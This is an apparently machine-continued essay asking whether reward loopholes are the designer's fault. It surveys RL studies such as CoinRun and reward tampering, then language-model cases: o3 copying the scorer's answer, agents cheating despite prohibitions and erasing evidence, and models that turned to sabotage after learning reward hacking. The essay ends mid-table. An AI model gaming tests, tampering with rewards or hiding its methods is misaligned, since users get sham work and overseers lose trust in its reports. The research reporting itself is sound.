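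In one test, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Water earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 rewards tested, every one that beat the best purely fitness-based reward also penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, since agents with too strong an incentive to avoid thirst did not eat often enough.

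A year later, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) showed how large the difference can be. Its simulated bird hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees a worm only when it is on the same square, and it cannot remember which corridors it has already checked.

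The researchers searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square. The best mixture weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | About 2 |
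| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Rewarded for eating and novelty | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Can keep track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The bird whose reward was the designer's own goal almost starved, and did far worse than one that moved at random. The novelty reward worked because it kept the bird moving through the corridors, which partly made up for its lack of memory. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Novelty helped there too, until the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere. With that much foresight or more, no reward did better than the plain one for eating.

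Under the four-step argument for the designer's-error view, an algorithm that finds an optimal policy is not at fault, but the forgetful bird's algorithm didn't find one. A defender of the view can reply that the designer chose this algorithm and should have fitted the reward to it. Sorg and colleagues give designers much the same advice. Sorg, Lewis and Singh later developed a method for improving the reward while the agent is running, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010).

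But a reward fitted to the learner no longer represents the goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that rewards often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. If an engineer gave the bird a perfect memory but left the reward unchanged, the helpful reward would become a loophole. Eating a worm adds 0.147, while repeating an action from ten steps ago adds about 0.89, so the improved bird would have little reason to eat.

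### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The player starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and monsters, and earns reward only by collecting a coin at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues a different goal in new situations. It differs from a loophole because the agent earns low reward.

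Later tests confirmed that the coin had little effect on what the agent did. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a similar agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

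The reward was correct. On every training level, an agent that pursued the coin would have earned as much as one that tried to reach the right-hand end, so the reward did not favor either goal. Shah and colleagues call such feedback underspecified, whereas the feedback behind a loophole is incorrect.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When they replaced the bot with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own past rewards. It scored far below an agent that moved at random. The researchers found this case in an existing system, but they built many of their other examples to produce the effect, so the collection is poor evidence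 of how common the problem is.

The designer's-error reply is a good one for CoinRun, because the designers chose to put every coin in the same place. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, an agent trained with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

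The training levels do not explain everything, though. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained had an "actor" that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The two parts had learned different wrong goals from the same levels and the same reward, so the learning process must have helped determine which goal each learned.

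The same researchers trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner. They then scattered the cheese over a small region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The mouse kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large. In this case the training data did distinguish finding the cheese from going to the corner, but the learner didn't make full use of the difference.

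Designers can also think of only so much variety to include in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic. She always met her friends in restaurants, so it learned to book restaurants, and it keeps booking them during the pandemic, when she would rather have a video call. To prevent this through training data alone, the designers would have had to vary everything that might one day change.

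Armstrong and colleagues tried changing the algorithm instead. Their company's proprietary method used images from the new levels, without rewards, to produce two guesses about the goal. A person then picked the right one, and after further training on it, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without the person's answer, an agent that pursued both guesses got it in 65.42%. The better agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, but the result shows that a learner can detect that its goal is ambiguous, which the standard learner never did.

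### Whether trained agents aim for reward

So far, "the agent maximises reward" has described both what an algorithm is for and what a trained agent is trying to do. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that an algorithm designed to maximise reward need not produce an agent that tries to maximise it. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. He expects that reinforcement learning will not usually produce one.

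Turner's argument concerns what reward does inside a learning system. Suppose Alice presses a button whenever her robot puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out that the button causes this strengthening. Turner sees no reason for the robot to seize the button, because its training never strengthened plans about the button. The robot may even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer cares about rubbish.

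Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He says training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. If the goal is the only red object in the room, training favours agents that reach red objects as strongly as it favours agents that want reward. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly care about other things.

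If Turner is right, the designer's-error view is wrong about what a reward is. It assumes that Alice writes down a goal and the agent adopts it. Turner compares reward to a chisel that shapes the agent, and advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise. Alice would then need to ask what a reward will strengthen in this particular learner, and a perfect statement of her goal might be the wrong reward to use. CoinRun fits this account well, because rewarding the agent for coins strengthened a habit of running to the right.

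Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning rewards from human comparisons, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will tend to favour the first approach. For example, if Alice can't tell whether the robot has cleaned the room or swept the rubbish under the rug, she will press the button in either case. A robot that wants the button pressed will then collect easy reward that a robot that wants a clean room would pass up.

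CoinRun cannot settle this dispute. In training, going right and getting the coin earned exactly the same reward, so Christiano's argument, which relies on a difference in reward, did not apply. Moving a few of the coins created a difference, and the agents did learn to follow the coin. But following the coin is still different from wanting reward for its own sake. In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes suggested the more modest claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward.

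The answer also depends on the algorithm. In 2023, Turner added a note to his essay saying it was about methods that adjust a policy directly through trial and error, without planning. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Reward is clearly the target for a program that solves the can-collecting robot's equations. Turner has since accepted that his original argument is weaker for language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Some of them knowingly exploit the tests that score their work, but that alone doesn't show whether their goal is the reward or just a passing result.

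A defender can say that the designer should know what her algorithm does with a reward. That is reasonable for the equation solver, but specialists still disagree about how rewards affect a large neural network, so it would be harsh to call a designer incompetent for guessing wrong.

### Agents that change the reward itself

The textbook boundary between agent and environment puts the computation of reward beyond the agent's control. In practice, a program on a nearby computer usually computes the reward from sensor data, and a user may update that program. An agent that acts in the world might be able to interfere with the program, the sensors or the user. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call such interference reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and they exclude cases where the agent only exploits a badly written reward. One of their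 examples is a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A capable agent might be able to use the bug to set its own score.

Their main example is a grid with one diamond and two rocks. Alice wants the diamond in the goal area and the rocks kept out. At each step the agent receives

R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

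Alice intends a = 1 and b = −1, but the program starts with the two values swapped. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the values. Two squares on the grid also flip a and b between 1 and −1 when the agent stands on them.

A standard agent sets both numbers to 1 and then gathers everything. Everitt and colleagues compare it with agents that judge every future by their current reward program, even if that program later changes. Such an agent gains nothing by changing a number, because it would still judge the result by the current program. It could still have a reason to prevent corrections, since its later self will act on the corrected program. One version of the agent takes this into account when it plans, and another ignores it.

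| Agent | Behaviour | Final reward per step, as received | Final reward per step, as Alice intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Flips the numbers, gathers everything | 3 | −1 |
| Judges by present reward, plans for later changes | Avoids the user, gathers rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges by present reward, ignores later changes | Accepts the correction, gathers the diamond | 1 | 1 |

All three agents start with the same faulty reward in the same grid, so whether Alice gets her diamond depends only on the algorithm. A better-written reward would not reliably stop the standard agent. Alice could add a penalty for standing on the special squares, but outside a toy grid the penalty would be part of the program that the agent can rewrite.

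The third agent's good behaviour depends on conditions, such as that the reward program must affect the world only through the agent's own choices. Everitt and colleagues concede that many real settings won't fully meet such conditions. They also wrote that agents at the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. In 2024 Anthropic trained a Claude model on tasks that encouraged increasingly serious cheating, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model did change the code, but in far fewer than 1% of trials.

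Those who blame the designer would reply that somebody left the reward program within the agent's reach. In the grid, Alice could put a wall around the two squares. Everitt and colleagues partly agree, since they treat tampering as a flaw in the objective the designers set up, not as a case of an agent learning the wrong goal. But their main remedy is a different kind of agent. A wall blocks only the routes the designer knows about, and few people would expect a game's controls to give access to its code.

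### What the reply saves

Somebody chose the bird's memory, the position of the coins and the location of the reward program. That is enough to settle who must answer for the damage, since a learning algorithm can't be held responsible for anything. But people choose every part of a machine they build, so by the same reasoning a robot whose wheel falls off is also a case of designer's error. Understood this broadly, the designer's-error view is true of every failure and doesn't help an engineer find the fault.

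The original view was more useful because it made a testable prediction: if the algorithm was not at fault, the right repair would be a change to the reward or environment. CoinRun mostly supports this, since moving a few coins was enough. The bird example does not, because changing the reward helped only by replacing a correct reward with one that didn't match the goal, and a better memory helped more. In the grid example, either a wall or a different algorithm would work, and the view gives no reason to call one the correction and the other a workaround.

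The broader version can still be informative if its proponents name a particular choice and show that a competent designer would have made a different one. By this standard, CoinRun's designers did nothing wrong, because they wanted agents that could finish new levels of the same kind, with the coin at the end, and they got them. Someone who trained an agent the same way today for levels where the coin's position varies would have much less of an excuse.

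A defender could also limit the view to loopholes. The starving bird and the CoinRun agent both earned little reward, so neither had found a loophole, and neither case counts against the four-step argument. But bad behaviour alone would then no longer show that the reward is wrong. Alice would first have to check how much reward her robot received. If it was high, she should suspect the reward or the machinery that computes it. If it was low and the robot was behaving competently, she should look at the training data and the learner before she rewrites the reward.

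## Can a careful designer avoid loopholes?

The designer's-error view explains less if a careful person in Alice's position would have left the same loophole. If most trained people would have left it, telling designers to take more care is unlikely to prevent the next one.

### Thirty designers and four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people at four American universities design a reward. They called the participants experts, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. The group included 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five research master's students and one postdoctoral researcher.

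The task was a 200-step version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could not eat while thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The designers of the ten best agents would get an extra $10.

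A simple reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise was correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards or penalties meant to guide the agent, and 16 of the 30 participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Most of the faulty rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite corners.

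One participant gave a reward of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. An agent that stays at the water is hungry but rarely thirsty, so it earns about 0.45 per step. By a rough calculation, travelling between food and water earns about 0.67 per step if they are three steps apart, but only 0.41 if they are nine steps apart, because the agent often gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back. At nine steps, the optimal policy is therefore never to eat. The participant had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent stay at the water.

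Booth and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to how people think about reward. Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from worst to best and gave each a number to match. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add these numbers up over time.

The study also looked for overfitting, meaning that a reward is tailored to one learning algorithm and works badly with others. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, an algorithm achieved about 138,000 steps without hunger during training with the discarded reward and about 1,000 with the submitted one. An overfitted reward doesn't necessarily contain a loophole, but a designer who changes the algorithm can't assume that the reward will still work.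 In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

These results partly support both sides. The mistakes were avoidable, since anyone who followed the textbook's advice to reward the goal rather than the way of reaching it would have got the answer right. But people who knew the field still made them, on a toy problem where Booth and colleagues had told them exactly how to measure success. An hour with one grid is limited evidence of what a professional could do with more time, though a professional's goal is also usually harder to measure.

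### Rewards that prefer a crash

Published research gives a better idea of what people do with more time. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning, and studied ten of them closely, mostly with help from their authors. They applied eight "sanity checks", six of which gave results that are easy to summarise:

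| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| How much risk of crashing does it accept? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenage driver's |
| Do trained agents show a loophole? | No catastrophic ones |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | 8 of 8 who described their process did |
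| Does the paper fully describe the problem? | 1 of 10 did |

(The other two checks look for outcomes that the reward leaves out or counts twice.)

The check on risk finds the crash rate at which a reward makes driving exactly as good as staying parked. Suppose a safe trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns -990. Even with this penalty, driving is the better choice if the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 100. If trips are 10 kilometres long, that is about one crash every 1,000 kilometres. Under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving would be at least as good as staying parked even for a driver who crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine came from a racing game, so it would be unfair to hold it to this standard.

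Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a penalty large enough for real roads would teach an untrained car never to move. They answer that designers can start training with a small penalty and raise it as the car improves, as long as they keep this temporary reward separate from the true one.

They sympathise with the designer's-error view and complain that the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" unfairly blame an agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. Their second check supports this view, because comparing a crash with a parked car takes a few minutes of arithmetic. Looking for loopholes in advance is much harder. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to work out by hand whether a driving reward encourages some unwanted behaviour, and reports finding no comprehensive way to validate rewards apart from these eight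 checks.

### Tools for designers

Designers do better with help. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues developed a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences. The person ranks some examples of behaviour, and the score compares that ranking with the reward's ranking. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. With four examples there are six pairs, so a reward that reverses one of them scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

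Eleven practitioners then chose between two rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent. They picked the better one 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designers had seen the score and 20% when they had not. Even with the score, designers adjusted their weights 44 times on average, and their agents still missed the pad in more than a third of attempts.

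Both studies are small, but they suggest that part of the problem is a lack of good tools. But the score only covers behaviour that somebody has ranked, so a reward could match a person's ranking of every recorded landing and still favour a trick that no agent has yet tried.

Rewards that many researchers share can have loopholes too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the hand-written rewards that come with standard robotics benchmarks. In walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, two simple scripts that made it hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much reward as the best trained agents. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two of the paper's authors judged whether the movements looked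 natural, but the small panel matters little for the walking result, since rocking in place is clearly not walking.

### Why a nearly correct reward is not safe

If designers can't be expected to write exactly the right reward, perhaps one that is close enough will do. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) works out when a close reward is guaranteed to be good enough. It calls the reward that expresses the intended goal the true reward, and the one the designer writes a proxy. The pair is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the return on the proxy but lowers the return on the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

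The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is unhackable if the robot can only clean a room fully or not at all, because any gain on the proxy is worth at least 1 to the owner and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

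The proxy that leaves out only the kitchen also becomes hackable if the robot can choose at random. One policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so it averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Another cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, so it averages 0.6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

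Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem covers any collection of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means there is room to adjust the probability of every action slightly up or down. Over such a collection, two Markov rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem, because the set of all such policies also contains an open set.

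The reason is geometric. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These visit counts are coordinates, so every policy is a point in space. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the matching reward. A reward therefore acts like a direction, and a policy's return depends on how far along that direction it lies. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some short step raises one return and lowers the other, and an open set of policies has room for that step.

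For example, suppose the true return is 10x + y, where x and y are visit counts that can vary separately, and the proxy is 10x. Raising x by 0.001 and lowering y by 0.02 increases the proxy by 0.01 but reduces the true return by 0.01. If y had a smaller weight, it would have to fall further relative to the rise in x, but some change would still raise the proxy and lower the true return.

With a finite set of policies, such as those that always take the same action in the same state, the points have gaps between them. If we start with the true reward and slowly tilt its direction until two policies first tie, the new reward has lost one distinction but reversed none, so it is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward exists whenever at least two of the policies have different visit counts. This doesn't help Alice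 much, because the construction starts from the true reward she was trying to find.

The theorem is compatible with the designer's-error view, because an exactly equivalent reward is still safe and the designer could in principle have written one. But it also means that a nearly correct reward isn't guaranteed to be safe. Skalse and colleagues add that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable when treated as a proxy for everything people value.

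They acknowledge that the definition is very strict. Even the tiniest loss counts, as do pairs of policies that no training run would ever visit. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that, in practice, people had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more loosely, as a policy trained on the proxy earning less true reward than some ordinary starting policy. If the robot used to clean one room, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen doesn't lead to hacking in this sense, because the optimal policy for that proxy cleans at least two. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking under this looser definition. Improving on current behaviour is therefore a more realistic target for a designer.

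### When the agent improves and the reward stays the same

We can't learn from theory how often imperfect rewards do harm. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents of different sizes on each, and compared the proxy with the true reward as agent size increased.

| Environment | Proxies | True reward fell | Behaviour changed suddenly |
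|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Covid-19 restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Atari game *Riverraid* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal included short journeys for everyone, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small agents learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never joined, because this can raise the average speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 travel at 24 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 26 and the average across all 20 rises to 24.7, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

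A designer who had tested this reward only on small agents would have seen sensible driving. The driving changed suddenly at a certain agent size, so extending the earlier trend would not have predicted the change. Training time also mattered. One of the *Riverraid* proxies looked harmless as the agent grew, but with longer training the true reward first rose and then fell.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

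The researchers chose the flaws, so five failures out of nine is not an estimate of how often real designers fail. One of the five is also debatable. The insulin agent reduced the patient's health risk, as its proxy required, and counted as a failure only because the true reward measured the cost of treatment. The traffic result is a bigger problem for the designer's-error view, since a competent engineer might well choose average speed as a measure.

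Some recent work on language models finds a similar threshold. In the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited its reward 8% of the time, compared with 45% to 50% for models with 7 to 8 billion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exploits that appeared only after a certain point in training. In two settings they never appeared, possibly because the model needed more training to discover them. A test that finds no exploits may therefore just have ended too early.

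Other results suggest the opposite. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that used those features in combination. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but none closed the gap between visible and hidden test scores. In the worst tenth of runs, that gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

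Some of this gap is ordinary failure, since an agent can try to make its features work together and fail. Other cases were plainly cheating, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and better rewards each reduced exploits, but 11.9% remained with its largest model and best reward.

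The two patterns are compatible, because a more capable agent is better at finding loopholes and also better at doing the job properly. The traffic agents could learn the task only through the proxy, while the coding agents also had a written specification, which stronger models were better at meeting. In either case, Alice can't assume a reward she tested on one agent will work the same way with the next.

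### Constraints, testing and revision

Engineers can reply that they have never needed a perfect objective, and that the theorem still allows them to limit learning agents, test the results and revise the design. Skalse and colleagues themselves recommend limiting the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a policy before using it.

Limits can be easier to state than rewards. A lecture by Poupart (2025) on constrained reinforcement learning gives the example of a car that should arrive as early as possible while keeping its probability of collision below a fixed value. The designer chooses an acceptable risk directly instead of looking for a penalty that implies it. But Yoo, Zavala and Lee (2020) report that most applications have handled constraints by adding penalties to the reward, so the designer still has to choose the right size for the penalty.

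The best evidence for testing and revision comes from the driving papers. Under seven of the nine rewards, a crash scored higher than staying parked, but Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the behaviour the papers reported. They suggest that the designers had probably caught any such loopholes during trial and error. If so, people can get acceptable driving from a bad reward by watching the agent and adjusting the reward. But the traffic experiment shows that the adjustments suit the particular agent people watched, which is the weakness of this method.

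Practice has also changed since Skalse and colleagues wrote that hacking was usually avoidable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls hacking a major issue in production systems and describes designing a perfect objective and filtering every exploit out of training as extremely difficult. It proposes a further safeguard that monitors a model's internal activity during use and steers the model away from an exploit when signs of one appear. Engineers could fairly count this as another example of their method, but the safeguard doesn't depend on anyone having written the right reward.

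An experiment could settle the question by comparing hurried teams with experienced designers who have a clear goal, plenty of time and the best available tools, including alignment scores, constraints and hidden tests. Once the designers were satisfied, the researchers would freeze each reward and its safeguards, train much stronger agents on them in new environments, and pay outsiders to search for loopholes. If the careful teams left almost none while the hurried teams left many, it would be reasonable to blame loopholes on the designer's carelessness. If the careful teams' rewards kept failing as the agents improved, care would not be enough to prevent loopholes.

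None of these studies did all of this. Booth and colleagues gave participants an hour and no special tools, Pan and colleagues added the flaws on purpose, and neither study by Muslimani's teams tested whether the chosen rewards still worked with much stronger agents. Company records would also help if they showed how many loopholes teams found before release, how many they found afterwards, and how many of the later ones a known check would have caught.

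## Does the blame move when the agent understands what was wanted?

The bicycle agent that rode in circles had no way to learn that its designers wanted it to reach a destination. The designer's-error view developed around agents like this, and it is easy to accept for them because nobody can expect an agent to pursue a goal it has no information about.

Language models are different because Alice can write her instructions in English, and the model can often explain what she meant by them. If she asks it to repair a program, it can tell her that she wants the program to work and not merely to pass its tests. If it then rigs the tests, ignorance of what she wanted is no longer an obvious excuse.

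A finished model usually isn't learning while it works for Alice, so it receives no reward. A program may score its work, and researchers still call it reward hacking when the model exploits a flaw in that program, but the score doesn't train the model. This weakens the defence that the agent correctly maximised the reward as written. Alice set the job in words, and a model that rigs the tests has done that job badly.

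### What models say about their own exploits

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. One of METR's tasks was to make a small program run faster without changing its results. OpenAI's model o3 looked inside the running scoring program, found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also switched off a function that the scorer needed to measure the time properly.

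METR found exploits in 39 of o3's 128 runs (about 30%) on machine-learning research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks. It suggested the rates differed because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. That fits the designer's-error view quite well, since whoever set up the tasks decided what o3 could see.

o3's later answers fit less well with the view that reward loopholes are the designer's error. METR asked it whether its approach matched what the user had intended, and it answered no 10 times out of 10. METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted and cheated anyway.

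Later evidence is more mixed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 report from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which models had to solve security exercises within set rules. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes. When AISI asked them about it, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI says may reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

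The two results are easier to reconcile than they seem because METR asked about the user's intention, while AISI asked about prohibited or suspicious actions. A model could admit that the user wanted something else and still maintain, without contradiction, that the rules allowed what it did.

A model's answer afterwards is also weak evidence of what it considered while working. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their step-by-step reasoning. In those cases, "the model knew" may mean only that it would have answered correctly if asked. In other cases, the model explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

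An explicit prohibition leaves less room for misunderstanding. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a later METR study in which an Anthropic agent exploited loopholes after a programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds. An OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. These are single cases, but erasing the evidence is hard to explain as a misreading of the instructions.

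### What happens when cheating is allowed

A model's understanding of an exploit also seems to affect what the model learns from it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, using either extra documents or hints in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's real training runs. One way to cheat was to make the program exit with a success code before the tests had checked anything.

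The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also misbehaved in ways they had not trained. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of tests.

They then repeated the training with an instruction that presented cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. By contrast, The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports worse behavior elsewhere in models that learned to cheat under a strict prohibition.

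Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with an openly available model, Llama 3.3. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a correct program would fail and cheating was the way to earn reward. Afterwards they averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors it, and whether it would frame a colleague to gain influence.

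| Training | Learned to cheat? | Wider misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes closed | No | Low |
| Loopholes open, no permission | Yes | Higher (0.25 to 0.36 across runs) |
| Loopholes open, permission in the instructions | Yes | About the same as in models that never learned to cheat |
| Loopholes open, after reading documents that approve of cheating | Yes | Highest (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) |

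The runs with and without permission had the same problems, faulty tests and loopholes. If the reward were the designer's only mistake, she would have made the same mistake in both runs, yet one resulting model was much worse than the other.

A likely explanation is that Alice now specifies the task twice, once in her instructions and once in the reward. If she asks for working programs but rewards rigged tests, training reinforces behavior the model associates with misconduct. Giving the model permission to rig the tests removes this contradiction but leaves the loophole open. The contradiction couldn't arise for the bicycle agent because it couldn't read instructions.

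Permission also makes it less clear what counts as a loophole. In one of their instructions, Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests. A program that exits early achieves that goal, even though Alice still has no use for it.

The remedy is not fully reliable. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the remedy on models trained to write insecure code and found that they hadn't unlearned the bad behaviour, since an instruction as short as "You are evil" could bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide such behaviour until a particular context triggers it.

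Jose and Stastny wrote the documents in the last row of the table, about 56,000 in all, to present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weak spots. The model that read them spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own exploits. After training, it was nevertheless worse than the models that had read nothing, although a developer relying on its stated opinions would have expected it to do better.

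### The same loopholes with different models

Two exact solvers given the same version of the can-collecting problem will find the same best return. The reward and the environment determine that return, so it makes sense to look for the fault there. Language models given the same task, however, differ widely.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

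| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
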